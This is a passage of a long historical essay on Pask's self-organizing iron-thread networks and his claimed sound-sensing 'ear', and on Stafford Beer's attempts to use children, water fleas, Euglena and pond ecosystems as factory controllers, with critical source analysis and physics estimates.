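At the 1959 conference, Allen Newell, an American researcher who was building programs that imitated human problem-solving, questioned Pask about the natural historian. Newell described how he and his colleagues modelled a person solving logic problems. They wrote a program that reproduced the first small piece of the person's behaviour, then continued until it went wrong, repaired it and started again from the beginning. He said they had also tried starting with a rough description and filling in the details later, but it had never worked. He asked how their step-by-step method compared with Pask's.

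Pask answered that his distinction existed only because observers have limits. An observer who could know everything would describe the state of a system completely and divide the system into parts with definite functions. For real observers, analysing a dog or an elephant in this way would be too difficult or too costly, but they can still make use of the animal. Pask compared this to his conversation with Newell. Each assumed the other was a similar human being who understood the same language, and neither needed to know how the other's brain worked.

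Newell called this a partial answer and asked whether it meant that people worked from a functional description, which covers what a thing does but not what it is made of. Pask agreed, but added that the language of the description keeps changing. People in a conversation may introduce a subject with no logical connection to the previous one and still relate the two.

Newell's program had to reproduce the steps by which a person reached an answer, so that he could compare it with the person's behaviour and find where it failed. Pask's natural historian only had to interact successfully with the system. This aim is more modest and often sensible, but it is harder to test because it is harder to fail at.

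### When training is complete

Pask acknowledged that successful training could end a network's self-organization, the quality he was trying to use. If a trainer keeps rewarding a network until its behaviour is fully consistent, an observer can describe it in a single reference frame, although nobody could have predicted which one. The network has then "been trained not to be a self-organizing system" and has become a finite learning machine.

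His 1961 lecture gives a way to measure this. The Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster, who worked with Pask at the University of Illinois, had proposed that a system organizes itself while its redundancy is rising. Pask wrote redundancy as

R = 1 − H / H_max

H is the variety of the system's behaviour, measured as a logarithm, and H_max is its greatest possible value. Four amplifiers that are each either firing or silent have 16 possible patterns, so H_max is 4 bits. If all 16 patterns are equally common, H is also 4 and R is 0. If training leaves only two equally common patterns, H falls to 1 and R rises to 0.75. When only one pattern remains, R is 1 and cannot rise further, so by von Foerster's definition the self-organization has finished.

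Growth can postpone this. If the network with two patterns gains four more amplifiers and still produces only two patterns, H_max doubles to 8 bits and R rises from 0.75 to 0.875. Pask saw a logical difficulty, because an observer who adds four amplifiers to his list of variables is, strictly speaking, describing a different system. He concluded that a self-organizing system was either rather limited or, taken literally, impossible. He kept the term because it suited cases like developing embryos, where the structure becoming organized is itself changing.

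A finished controller might be acceptable to a factory manager, and an engineer might even be able to copy it in ordinary components. But it would be less useful against the unforeseen disturbances that had first interested Pask and Beer, unless somebody was ready to train it again.

### Resistor networks that adjust themselves

Several groups now train physical networks whose resistances change according to local conditions. One method is coupled learning, which compares two states of the same circuit. In the free state, the trainer applies the input voltages and lets the outputs settle. In the clamped state, the trainer applies the same inputs and also holds the outputs slightly closer to the desired values. *Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks* (2025) gives the change in each connection as

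Δk = (γ/η) [(ΔV_F)² − (ΔV_C)²]

Here k is the connection's conductance, ΔV_F and ΔV_C are the voltages across it in the free and clamped states, γ is the learning rate and η measures how far the trainer nudges the outputs. If a connection has 0.5 volts across it in the free state and 0.4 in the clamped state, the term in brackets is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so the conductance rises. A higher conductance tends to reduce the voltage, bringing it closer to the clamped value.

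In *Harnessing intuitive local evolution rules for physical learning*, Ezraty, Stern and Rubinstein (2025) came closer to Pask's arrangement, because their trainer controls only the inputs and outputs while the material changes according to its own physical rule. They simulated networks of water-filled tubes whose resistance to flow changes with the pressure difference across them. At each step the trainer measures the output pressures, calculates the errors and applies new pressures that change the tubes' resistance. If an output is too high, the tubes leading to it generally become more resistant, so more pressure is lost on the way. After training on 30 iris flowers, the networks identified, on average, the species of more than 93% of the other 120.

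The trainer in both methods knows the correct output for every training example, and the size and direction of the error determine the correction. Ezraty and colleagues' trainer also needs to know which points the tubes connect. Pask's trainer needed neither piece of information and only had to recognize a good outcome. This is a great advantage when nobody knows the right response. But a rise in current did not indicate how the network could be improved, so the network had to find improvements by trial, which would probably have become very slow as the number of possible structures grew.

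The newer work also keeps to the designer's reference frame. In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu, Alyahya and colleagues (2026) showed in simulation that transistor networks trained by local voltage comparisons could learn larger tasks than before and tolerate imperfect hardware. They still treat an imperfection as something the circuit should work in spite of, as did the engineers who rejected Pask's bad valve. The materials most like Pask's threads are probably the networks of electrochemically grown nanowires that *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (2025) describes. The wires' conductances adapt to electrical signals, and a trainer can use the networks without reaching each wire separately.

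## The ear: what was done and what the record shows

Pask believed that rewarded growth could enable a thread network to detect things it previously could not. In his 1960 paper he explained how this might happen, using vibration and acidity as examples. He reported that it had happened, with sound and with magnetism, in six sentences of the discussion printed after the paper.

### How a slight sensitivity could become a receptor

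Vibration, acid and magnets all affect iron threads slightly. Pask expected such disturbances to act at a network's boundary, each changing the network's activity a little.

Most of these changes would have no consequences, because the disturbances that caused them would bring no extra current and the threads would gain nothing. But if a trainer raised the current whenever the network responded to a vibration, the extra current would arrive while the responding region was active, so more iron would grow there. Pask argued that this growth would duplicate and enlarge whatever had responded. Each new vibration would then produce a larger response and bring more current, until the region had become a specific receptor for vibration. If finer distinctions also brought extra current, the network could keep refining the receptor.

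The weak step in this argument is from growth to sensitivity. Extra current adds iron, but more iron does not always make a region easier to shake. Several new fibrils (fine filaments) might pick up more vibration than one did, but a single thread would stiffen and move less as it thickened. The reward can favour the useful kind of growth only if many small changes occur in the dish and the trainer responds to their different results. This could happen, since branches were always growing and dissolving, but it would take many trials.

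The trainer also has to withhold the reward when the network responds while there is no sound. Otherwise a network that is always active will receive as much current as one that responds only to sound.

### Pask's answer to McCarthy

The American computer scientist John McCarthy chaired the discussion of Pask's paper at the 1959 conference. He asked whether Pask had tried other stimuli, such as pH. Pask answered that he and his colleagues had made an ear and a magnetic receptor. The ear could distinguish between sounds of about 50 and 100 hertz. Training took roughly half a day. Once the network could recognize sound at all, it learned more quickly to tell two sounds apart. Pask added that the ear looked rather like an ear and was a gap in the thread structure containing fibrils that resonated with the sound. He said he could offer nothing more detailed than this "qualitative assertion".

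Pask's account deserves some weight because he did the work himself and described it in public within about three years of the first experiment. But he did not say how loud the sounds were, how they reached the dish, or what response counted as distinguishing them. The diagrams in his paper show the general arrangement of amplifiers and electrodes but no circuit for the ear. He did not give the number of trials, and he described no test of an untrained network for comparison.

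The number of trials matters because a few successes can easily be luck. If a network has an even chance of responding correctly to each tone, it will get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time. An experimenter who watches a changing dish for half a day has many opportunities to see a run like that.

Pask said nothing more about the magnetic receptor. A response to magnets is plausible, because iron is magnetic and a strong enough magnet would bend the fibrils. It is harder to know whether training made the network more responsive.

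Bird and Di Paolo also credit Pask with a network that was sensitive to differences in pH. Pask did not claim this in his answer to McCarthy, who had explicitly asked about pH. In his paper he wrote that a network could learn to sense acidity, but he did not report one that had. A response to acid would also be a poor test of training, since acid dissolves both trained and untrained iron threads.

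The mistake may be connected with a wrong reference. Bird and Di Paolo cite Pask's 1958 symposium paper for all three devices. They also cite page 262 of that paper for a quotation that is on page 262 of the 1960 conference volume, in the same discussion. Their description of the two frequencies therefore probably comes from Pask's answer to McCarthy, on the page before, and should not count as a second, earlier report of the result.

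The passage on page 262 is part of Pask's reply to Bastin, of King's College, Cambridge, who had asked whether the sense organ was only an illustrative model. Pask said it was more than that, because a machine that builds its own sense organs keeps changing the boundary between itself and its surroundings. He added that such a machine should contain cruder, older receptors alongside the newer ones that had developed from them. A cruder receptor beside the finer one in the ear would have been strong evidence that the ear had developed in stages, and this reply was a good opportunity to report it. Pask said that observers ought to be able to find such receptors, but he did not say that he had found any.

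### The night on Baker Street

Beer's 2001 memoir describes a night's work in 1956 or 1957. According to Bird and Di Paolo, who quote the memoir, Beer and Pask had been cutting threads and watching them regrow, and wanted to try a more radical disturbance. Pask suggested making the network's survival depend on its response to sound. He reasoned that sound waves could in principle affect the cell because it was liquid, and proposed to find out whether it could learn to respond to the volume of sound.

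Pask and Beer connected one or more electrodes to instruments that measured the network's electrical response, and used an increase in current as the reward. They hung a microphone from the upstairs window over Baker Street and picked up the dawn traffic. While Beer leaned out of the window, Pask studied the cell and said solemnly, "It's growing an ear."

Beer insisted that these were Pask's exact words, although he could not remember how they had administered the reward. He may well have remembered a striking sentence for more than forty years and forgotten the circuit. But by his own account he was leaning out of the window at the crucial moment, so his memoir is good evidence that Pask believed the cell was growing an ear, but weaker evidence that it actually was.

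Traffic is also a bad stimulus for such a test because the experimenters could not switch it off to see whether the response stopped. Traffic generally gets heavier at dawn, and the threads were presumably growing over the same hours, so a rise in current could have come from either the noise or the growth.

Beer's story concerns the volume of sound and does not mention distinguishing 50 hertz from 100, so Pask's own report is the only evidence for that result. The two accounts agree only that a thread network seemed to become responsive to sound.

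### What the microphone was connected to

A microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, and Beer does not say in his story where that signal went. If a wire carried it to the electrodes, the microphone detected the sound and the network received a varying voltage. The network might still have learned to use the signal, but it would not have grown an ear, and the experiment would lose most of its interest. Wiring the microphone to the electrodes would have been the simplest connection to make at dawn after a sleepless night.

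The signal may instead have driven a loudspeaker beside the dish. Its sound would then have shaken the liquid and the threads, and the network could have become sensitive to their movement. This fits Pask's remark about sound waves in a liquid much better. Alternatively, the microphone may have been used only for the reward. A person or a device had to raise the current when noise and response coincided, and a microphone could have detected the noise while the sound itself reached the dish through the open window.

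Sound from the street would have had very little effect on the dish. At 80 decibels, roughly the level beside a busy road, a 50-hertz tone moves the air about 2 micrometres either way from rest. Glass and liquid are much heavier than air and move much less. A loudspeaker on the same bench could have shaken the dish harder.

The threads could have worked as a microphone through ordinary physics, turning even a small movement into an electrical signal. If two threads are 0.1 millimetres apart and a vibration changes the distance by 1 micrometre, the resistance of the liquid between them changes by about 1%. A steady current across the gap then acquires a small ripple at the frequency of the sound. Pask's amplifiers already responded to alternating signals from one another, so they might have responded to this one. Alexander Graham Bell used the same principle in 1876 in an early telephone transmitter,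 in which the speaker's voice moved a wire up and down in dilute acid.

### Fifty and one hundred hertz

The two frequencies Pask gave for the ear, 50 and 100 hertz, are the frequency of the British mains and its second harmonic, so the network may have been responding to electrical interference. This is an inference from the numbers, and neither Pask nor Beer reported such a fault. The electronics of the period produced plenty of interference at both frequencies. Alternating current in transformers and valve heaters can add a 50-hertz hum to nearby circuits, and a power supply that rectifies both halves of the mains cycle leaves a ripple at 100 hertz.

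Interference could explain the result only if something electrical changed with the tone, so a constant hum would not be enough. The equipment that produced the tones could have caused such a change. If the loudspeaker's amplifier shared a power supply with the network, its varying demand for current would have put a small ripple on that supply at the frequency of the tone. The network could then have distinguished the tones even with the loudspeaker disconnected.

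The loudspeaker's wiring could also have acted on the electrode leads directly. For example, a wire carrying 1 amp of alternating current, 10 centimetres from a loop of leads enclosing 100 square centimetres, would induce about 6 microvolts in the loop at 50 hertz and about 12 at 100 hertz. A network that responded only to signal strength could then separate the two tones. These voltages are very small for a valve circuit, however, so a shared power supply seems the more likely cause.

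Hum could also have combined with a slightly inaccurate tone. A tone at 51 hertz and a hum at 50 drift in and out of step, so their combined strength rises and falls once a second. A slow network could follow this rhythm more easily than the tone itself, but the rhythm would disappear if the tone generator were exact.

Pask's figures of fifty and one hundred hertz may have an innocent explanation. They are round numbers, and he said only that the frequencies were of that order. He may also have driven his loudspeaker from the mains, which was a cheap source of a steady tone. But then the sound and the interference would have had exactly the same frequency, making it even harder to know which one the network responded to.

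The coincidence with the mains also depends on where Pask trained a network on the two frequencies, which he did not say. Beer's memoir places the first ear in London, but Pask spent part of this period at the University of Illinois, and American mains runs at 60 hertz, with a second harmonic of 120. If he did the training in Illinois, the coincidence mostly disappears.

### Could the fibrils have resonated?

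Pask's statement that the fibrils resonated is specific enough to check. A fibril attached at one end behaves like a tiny diving board, whose lowest natural frequency in air is

f = 0.56 (d/4) √(E/ρ) / L²

Here d is the fibril's thickness, L its length, E the stiffness of the material and ρ its density. For solid iron, E is about 211 billion pascals and ρ is 7,870 kilograms per cubic metre, so √(E/ρ) is about 5,180 metres per second. With a thickness of 0.1 millimetres, the numerator is 0.56 × 0.000025 × 5,180 = 0.0725. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives a length of 0.038 metres, or 38 millimetres.

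The liquid makes resonance much harder, because a moving fibril drags some of it along. At 50 hertz, the layer of water that moves with the fibril is about 0.08 millimetres thick. That thickness is comparable to the radius of a fibril 0.1 millimetres thick, but sixteen times the radius of one 0.01 millimetres thick. The last column of the table compares the fibril's swing at its natural frequency with how far a steady force of the same strength would bend it. The values come from the standard solution for a cylinder oscillating in a viscous liquid, with the density and viscosity of water.

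| Thickness | Frequency | Length needed in air | Swing in water, relative to a steady force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 50 Hz | 38 mm | 2.3 times |
| 0.1 mm | 100 Hz | 27 mm | 3.3 times |
| 0.01 mm | 50 Hz | 12 mm | 0.3 times |
| 0.01 mm | 100 Hz | 8.5 mm | 0.4 times |

The thinner fibrils would not resonate at all, moving less at their natural frequency than under a steady push. The thicker ones would resonate weakly, and because of the extra mass of the water, they would need to be about a tenth shorter to be tuned to a given frequency. With forces of equal strength, a thick fibril tuned to 50 hertz would swing six or seven times as far at 50 hertz as at 100, which is enough to tell the two tones apart.

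A thread 0.1 millimetres thick and more than 30 millimetres long would stretch across much of a small dish, though, which is too long for a fibril in a gap. Real deposits may have been porous and therefore more flexible than solid iron, but to halve the required length, the ratio of stiffness to density would have to fall to a sixteenth of its value for solid iron. A clump of metal at the tip would also lower the frequency, and Pask gave no measurements that would rule this out.

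Pask may have meant something looser by "resonate", perhaps only that he could see the fibrils shaking when the sound was on. The network could have separated the tones without any tuned fibrils. A small loudspeaker usually produces much less sound at 50 hertz than at 100, so a network sensitive only to the strength of the shaking would have responded differently to the two tones. The tones could also have shaken different parts of the network by making ripples of different lengths on the liquid's surface. Ripples on water are about 6 millimetres long at 50 hertz and 3.6 millimetres at 100.

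Pask quite likely had a dish whose electrical output changed when it vibrated. It is less likely that fibrils tuned to the two frequencies were responsible. Interference could have produced the discrimination even if the dish did not sense vibration. If the dish did respond to vibration, it may have done so from the beginning, and Pask described no test of an untrained network that would show what the reward had added.

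### The end of the chemical work

Pask wrote the 1960 paper as an assistant research professor at the University of Illinois, where the US Office of Naval Research supported the work. Bird and Di Paolo report that he continued to investigate electrochemical systems in depth there, but they lacked clear information about how he had carried out the ear experiments.

The paper already contains reasons to stop using iron threads. Pask thought they were useful for explaining his ideas but had limited practical use, and he expected different tasks to need different materials. For a chemical plant, he imagined a control mechanism that grew on a catalytic surface inside the reaction vessel and that a manufacturer would sell by the cubic foot. It might sense the acidity of the mixture, but nobody could point to the part that did so.

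Pask also argued that other processes could replace growth. A machine could activate some of a large number of existing amplifiers instead of creating new ones, and it could start with everything connected and remove connections instead of growing them. He could therefore count electronic networks, including some at Illinois, and computer programs as self-organizing systems. But he expected such programs to use conventional input and output devices, so they would lack what had made the ear remarkable, which was that it grew its own sensor.

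Pask's later machines used ordinary sensors. *Pask Present* (Glanville and Müller, 2008), the catalogue of an exhibition in Vienna, describes his *Colloquy of Mobiles*, shown in London in 1968. It had five large hanging figures that rotated and signalled to one another with light and sound, and some of them carried photocells. Pask was interested in what the figures and visitors might learn about one another, but he chose the photocells beforehand.

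None of Pask's own works was available for the exhibition because, as Glanville writes in the catalogue, they do not survive. The University of Vienna opened an archive of his surviving papers in November 2007, which is the obvious place to look for any circuit diagram or notebook he may have kept from the ear experiments.

### Later threads

Artists have done much of the later work on growing metal threads. Richard Brown, a British artist with a degree in computers and cybernetics, made his *Electrochemical Glass* in 1997. He set copper, aluminium and iron on cotton wool in a conductive solution between sheets of glass, and the metals formed a weak battery. For eight years the piece showed mostly traces and deposits. Then, over several months in 2005, it grew tentacle-like iron dendrites. According to Glanville and Müller's catalogue, Brown did not know of Pask's work when he made the piece.

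By 2006 Brown had begun a series of experiments that referred explicitly to Pask's ear. His project notes, *Paskian Arts Research* (2006), describe trying combinations of iron, copper and aluminium in six cells at 20 volts. In another experiment he put two copper electrodes in ferrous sulphate solution on watercolour paper and photographed the growth about every two minutes. He called this a replication, but he repeated only the deposition of metal, without training or sound. Unlike Pask's platinum electrodes, the positive copper electrode dissolves, and its copper deposits more readily than iron does, so Brown's dendrites may have been partly copper.

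Another project, *Tuning Pask's Ear*, began at about the same time. *Roots* (2007), a page of notes on art inspired by Pask, describes the work of the project's two members, Jon Bird and the artist Andy Webster, but reports no test with sound. Bird grew metal in copper sulphate between electrodes about 200 micrometres apart, on devices borrowed from biotechnology that could have provided many inputs and outputs. After five minutes, metal had grown all along the conducting tracks instead of only at the electrodes, because the solution had dissolved the protective varnish. Webster used solar power to grow sculptures of clustered metal.

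In 2008 Bird and Di Paolo wrote that they knew of no independent replication of Pask's experiments. Bird was better placed than most to know, since he had tried to grow such threads himself. The polymer dendrite experiments of 2026 are more exact than this earlier work, but they measured growth, impedance and exposure to water vapour, and did not train a dendrite to respond to sound.

The exhibition in Vienna included several works related to Pask's device. Roman Kirschner's *Roots*, which visitors saw on video, grew iron filaments and produced sound, whereas Pask's ear was supposed to detect it. In Brown's *Electrochemical System* (2008), copper dendrites in separate glasses competed for current from one supply, much as Pask's threads had. On a demonstration slide from Axon Technologies, a connection grew when the operator applied a voltage and receded when the operator changed a switch.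 None of these exhibits was meant to test whether a network could learn to detect something new.

Brown's *Electrochemical Synthesiser* (2007) is the most useful to anyone planning such a test. It amplifies the electrical activity between copper and aluminium in salt water and plays it through a loudspeaker. The reactions produce audible, complicated oscillations without any sound going in. If iron threads do something similar, an experimenter could also mistake the dish's own noise for a response.

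### An experiment that would settle the question

A good replication would use tones unrelated to the mains frequency, such as 73 and 127 hertz in a country with a 50-hertz supply. Batteries would power the networks, and a separate supply would power the loudspeaker. Half the dishes would receive extra current when they responded to the lower tone, and half when they responded to the higher one. The experimenters would measure the vibration at each dish and vary its strength at random, so that a network could not pass the test by responding to whichever tone shook it harder.

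The most important control is a second set of dishes whose rewards are unrelated to sound. Each would receive an exact copy of the current changes given to one of the trained dishes, but with the tones played in a different random order, so both sets would probably grow about as much iron. If the second set could distinguish the tones just as well, growth alone would explain the result. The experimenters should also test every dish before training, in case some can already do the task.

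The current has to stay constant during the tests, because a reward changes the current in the dish. If the experimenter kept rewarding one tone, the output for that tone would differ even if the network had learned nothing. A computer would choose the tones, and someone who did not know its choices would judge from the electrical recordings which tone had been playing. With two equally likely tones, a judge who guessed would get at least 30 out of 40 right only about once in 900 attempts.

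To detect interference, the experimenters would sometimes replace the loudspeaker with a silent electrical load carrying the same current. A network that still told the tones apart would be responding to interference from the wiring. If they used a microphone to control the rewards, as Beer and Pask may have done, they would disconnect it during the tests while the tones continued. The network should do as well as before if it could sense the sound itself, but fail if it had been relying on the microphone's signal.

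If a network passed all of this, the experimenters could look for the ear itself. They would film the fibrils at high speed to see whether they swung further at the rewarded tone. Then they would cut the fibrils away and, in other trained dishes, remove the same amount of iron elsewhere. If Pask was right about the gap and its fibrils, only removing the fibrils should leave a network unable to tell the tones apart, and the fibrils might grow back with further rewards.

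## Stafford Beer's experiments with animals and ponds

While Pask concentrated on iron threads, Beer looked for a living system that could run a factory. Gregory Cartelli's chapter in *Utopia Computer* dates the start of their work on organic fabrics to 1954. Beer published a progress report in April 1962 through ARTORGA, a small cybernetic society that he and Pask ran with Oliver Wells. By then he had tried children, water fleas, single-celled organisms and a tank of pond water, and only the children had done what he wanted.

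### The factory's missing part

Beer's cybernetic factory had three parts, which he called the T-, U- and V-machines. The T-machine would find patterns in figures about the company and its market. The U-machine would decide how to respond. The V-machine would turn the decision into instructions, for example to order stock or slow down a production line. Beer wanted to use a living system as the U-machine.

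By 1960 he had simulated such a factory at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, a United Steel division that made steel rods. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, his team sorted the mill's data into 19 categories, such as tons of steel bought, and combined them into 12 measures, six of the company and six of its surroundings. Staff calculated these measures every day and plotted them on boards in an operations room.

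The measures depended on ratios between expected and actual performance, and Beer corrected each forecast using the accuracy of earlier ones. If a model kept forecasting 100 tons a day and the mill kept producing 90, the correction would cut the next forecast by about a tenth without anyone needing to find the cause of the shortfall.

Beer was satisfied that a machine could take over this work. He argued that a V-machine must be possible too, because it was mathematically equivalent to a T-machine. This seems too quick, since recognizing that a mill has too much stock is a different job from working out how to get rid of it. Beer had no U-machine, so the mill's managers read the boards and made the decisions.

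He did know how he wanted the U-machine to behave. When two of Ashby's homeostats are connected, each changes its settings whenever its magnet swings too far, which alters the signal it sends to the other. They keep changing until both magnets are within their limits at once, a process Beer called mutual vetoing. In the factory, the U-machine would keep changing how it responded to the T-machine's patterns until the company and its market had both settled into acceptable states. That required a variable to represent the company's health, as the magnet's position did for the homeostat, and in 1960 Beer had not yet chosen one.

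When the weather changes, the populations in a pond shift until they reach a new balance, without anyone calculating what that balance should be. Beer hoped to connect such a system to a factory so that trouble in the factory would disturb the pond, and the pond's response would alter the factory, until the two reached a balance together.

### Children, and perhaps mice

In 1956 Beer set up games in which children solved simultaneous equations without knowing it. Coloured lights responded to each move and guided the next one. Pickering presumes that the children were Beer's own.

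A simple version might have two sliders, *x* and *y*, and two lamps. One lamp turns green when *x* + *y* = 10 and the other when *x* − *y* = 2. A child who sets both sliders to 5 turns the first lamp green. Moving them to 7 and 3 keeps it green but makes *x* − *y* equal 4, which is too high. At 6 and 4 both lamps are green, and the child has solved the equations without doing any algebra.

The lights were the input, the moves were the output, and the reward was getting the lights right. Beer counted this trial as a success. But children are easy subjects, because they quickly see that the lights are connected to their moves, and they want to win.

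Beer next considered having mice play the same game for cheese. Mice could not be expected to pay attention to coloured lamps, so he tried to devise a "mouse language" of connected boxes, ladders, see-saws and cages joined by pulleys. One mouse's movements would change what another mouse could do.

It is unclear whether Beer ever used real mice. Bird and Di Paolo write that he tried groups of mice, whereas *The Cybernetic Brain* lists the mice among his thought experiments but later refers to "Beer's experiments on mice". Beer's own report says that "some effort was made" to devise the language, but also that he had built no actual machines. Most likely, he designed apparatus for the mice but never ran it.

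Other animals certainly got no further than this. Beer considered rats and pigeons, whose learning abilities psychologists had already studied. He and Pask designed machines that would have used bees, ants or termites, but built none of them. Pask considered the larva of the yellow fever mosquito. Cartelli's chapter includes social insects and vertebrates among the life forms that Beer and Pask "recruited", which makes the experimental programme sound much larger than it was.

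### Water fleas and iron filings

Beer carried out many experiments with *Daphnia*, the water flea, a freshwater crustacean a few millimetres long. He put iron filings in the tank with dead leaves, and the animals swallowed enough iron to respond to a magnet. Electromagnets provided the input. A variable from outside the tank would set their strength, and their field would pull on the animals. For the output, Beer measured how the tank's electrical properties changed as the colony adapted.

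This looked promising at first because the field imposed a general pattern on the colony but left individual animals free to move unpredictably within it, and Beer wanted both. Unlike valves, the colony could also replace its losses by breeding.

Any organization that began to form soon collapsed. Beer blamed the water, which was gradually filling with tiny permanent magnets. Bird and Di Paolo attribute this to iron filings the animals had not eaten. In The Santiago Boys' interview *Andy Pickering* (2022), Pickering says instead that the *Daphnia* excreted the iron. Both may have happened, but excretion better explains why the problem grew steadily worse.

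The loose filings created a second difficulty, which would have mattered even if the colony had stayed organized. Iron moves towards a magnet and conducts electricity whether or not it is inside an animal, so a tank of water and filings with no *Daphnia* might also have given an electrical output that varied with the magnets. Beer would have needed to compare the colony with such a tank to know how much of the response came from the animals.

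Beer also had no way to reward the water fleas. He could push them about with magnets, but a *Daphnia* that moved as he wanted ate no better and bred no faster than one that did not.

### Euglena

Beer then turned to *Euglena*, a green single-celled organism that swims with a whip-like flagellum. He kept millions of them in a tank and compared them to a gas. *Euglena* swim towards moderate light but away from light above a critical level. With enough light, they photosynthesize and multiply by dividing. If they are in the dark for long, they lose their chlorophyll and live on organic matter in the water. They also affect one another by competing for nutrients, casting shade and producing waste.

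A small lamp served as the input, and a photocell measured how much of its light the culture absorbed. Beer's diagram of a "Euglena homeostat" also shows connections that let one photocell reading strengthen or weaken the light at another point, so that parts of the system could veto each other.

Using *Euglena* was much cleaner than using magnets and iron filings, because the organisms already responded to light and Beer didn't have to add anything to the water. But the cultures were very hard to maintain, and the *Euglena* had what Beer called "a distressing tendency to lie doggo" (keep still). He tried to isolate a livelier strain and failed.

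Even lively *Euglena* would have been awkward to use, because light affects them at different speeds. A brighter lamp makes them swim towards or away from it within seconds or minutes. Over days, it also makes the population grow, so the same lamp setting would produce a different photocell reading by the end of the week. A controller has to change as it learns, but this change would have happened even if it had learned nothing.

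### A tank of pond water

Beer suspected that a single species was not ecologically stable. A Dr Gilbert, who had been trying to improve the *Euglena* cultures, suggested using a whole ecosystem. Beer filled a large tank with random samples from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey. The tank contained many micro-organisms, a leech, the tiny crustaceans *Daphnia* and *Cyclops*, and *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish.

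Lamps and photocells again provided the input and output. The tank presumably sustained itself more easily than a pure culture, but Beer could not get it to control anything. Bird and Di Paolo say that its feedback to the outside world was too ambiguous. A darker reading might mean that algae had multiplied, animals had gathered in front of the photocell, or something had stirred up the mud. A factory might need to respond differently in each case.

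When Beer wrote his report in 1962, he had been experimenting with the tank in his spare time for about a year and was still tinkering with it "from time to time in the middle of the night". His daughter Vanilla remembered weekend walks to collect water from local ponds. Beer wanted an endowed project to pay for the research but did not get one. He had also begun to doubt whether anyone knew how to experiment on systems with so many possible states.

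### Paramecia

Accounts of the collaboration with Pask also mention paramecia, single-celled organisms that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. Food was the reward, so the colony would presumably have eaten better when its behaviour suited the task. The documentation is thin. Bird and Di Paolo's survey of the fabrics doesn't mention paramecia. Pask's 1960 paper gives a colony of micro-organisms as an example of a self-organizing network, but this isn't evidence that an experiment took place.

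In a 1986 book for general readers, Beer recalled that in 1950s England a computer made of micro-organisms had taken four hours to solve an equation that a bright schoolchild could solve in four minutes. He may have been thinking of the paramecia, but he did not name the species or the equation. Even if the story is accurate, it is impossible to tell without knowing the method how much of the work the cells did and how much the experimenters did in setting up the problem.

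Food is a sensible reward because a hungry organism already seeks it and a well-fed colony grows, much as an iron thread grows when it receives more current. But paramecia divide at most a few times a day, so a colony that learned only through differences in breeding would need days to show the effect of a reward.

### Why the organisms would not connect

The organisms had plenty of variety, which Beer had looked for first. He had difficulty with coupling, which means connecting two systems so that each affects the other in a useful way. Changes in the factory had to correspond reliably to changes in the tank and vice versa, and the factory's success had to make a difference to the organisms.

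Ashby's law of requisite variety, applied to the first of these, works against Beer. The law concerns the responses a controller can make, so states inside the pond count only if they change the signal the mill receives. If each of Templeborough's twelve measures can be low, normal or high, together they have 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. A photocell that can distinguish 100 levels of light gives the mill only 100 different signals, however many organisms are in the water. Three readings in a row could give a million signals, but only if the pond can produce every possible sequence and the right one follows each state of the mill. More photocells would also help, but someone would still have to decide what each reading should make the mill do.

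Beer thought this worry came from looking at the machine the wrong way. At the 1960 symposium he said one of Pask's dishes might be doing the equivalent of inverting a huge matrix for about ten cents. Nobody could read the answer, but he did not mind, because he only wanted to use it.

Beer was right that a controller need not display its answers. A thermostat controls a heater without displaying the temperature. But it works only because someone has connected its metal strip to the heater the right way round. If the connection is reversed, the thermostat heats a room that is already too hot. A pond would also need the right connection to the factory it was meant to control, and Beer could not work out what that connection was.

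Beer hoped that mutual vetoing would establish the connection for him. For example, if the lamp over the tank dimmed when orders fell, the organisms would redistribute themselves, which would change the photocell reading and, in turn, the mill's production. If that made things worse, the lamp would dim further and the pond would change again. So far this works like a homeostat.

A pond can adapt to dim light while the company goes bankrupt. Some species die back, others take their place, and the tank reaches a new balance. The homeostat could not settle with its magnet out of place, because Ashby had wired the stepping switches to the variable he wanted to protect. The pond maintains only its own balance, which has nothing to do with steel. Beer could have made the signal so harsh that no pond could settle under it, but that would probably have killed the organisms.

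Pask's threads avoided this second difficulty. A thread dissolves without current, so it cannot adapt to going without it, and the reward makes the active threads grow. The trainer still has to time the reward well, but he does not have to create a need for it.

*Euglena* could have come close to this. Suppose a dark photocell reading is good for the factory, and the lamp brightens a little whenever one occurs. The cells that darkened the reading by swimming into the beam would also receive the extra light, so they should multiply fastest. If their offspring inherited the tendency to swim into the beam, the culture would gradually become better at producing dark readings. The lamp would have to stay dim enough that the cells did not turn away. This design is speculative, and Beer's difficulty in finding a livelier strain suggests that it would have been slow, but it shows that living material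 does not rule out a reward like Pask's.

### A failure of practice or of principle?

Pickering (2006), in *The Science of the Unknowable*, argues that Beer's research failed "not on any point of principle". He holds that Beer never managed a useful coupling to a biological system of high enough variety, but that nothing had shown one was impossible. He adds that Beer had very little chance to succeed, since a few people working at home in their spare time would not have got very far with the electronic computer either.

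Pickering argues that living things already solve problems nobody can solve by calculation. The human body keeps its temperature nearly constant in all sorts of conditions, and a person who had to consciously manage every process involved would soon die. So it is not absurd to think that a pond could cope with changes that a manager cannot handle.

One could answer that coupling was the main problem and Beer had left it until last. Bodies and ponds sustain themselves well because evolution has tied their responses to their own survival over a very long time. It has not tied a pond's responses to the survival of a steel mill. To connect the two, someone has to work out which changes in the pond would help the mill and when, which is close to the management problem the pond was supposed to solve. Pickering himself said in 2022 that the biggest challenge was to translate the factory's variables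 into something the pond could "care about".

*The Cybernetic Brain* describes a later robot, built by Garnet Hertz at the University of California, Irvine, and driven by a giant Madagascan cockroach. The cockroach stands on a ball and steers the robot by turning the ball with its legs. When infrared sensors detect an obstacle, a light comes on in front of the insect, which tends to turn away from it. Coupling the cockroach to the robot was fairly easy because the insect's dislike of light happened to suit the task of avoiding obstacles, but Hertz had to know about this dislike and arrange the lights accordingly. The robot uses a fixed reaction, and Pickering notes that Beer and Pask had a more ambitious goal, the ability to adapt.

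Reservoir computing, a method that researchers developed in the early 2000s, offers more help to Pickering's side. The experimenter sends signals into a complicated system, leaves the system itself alone, and trains only the way its output is read. With three sensors, for example, the output might be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

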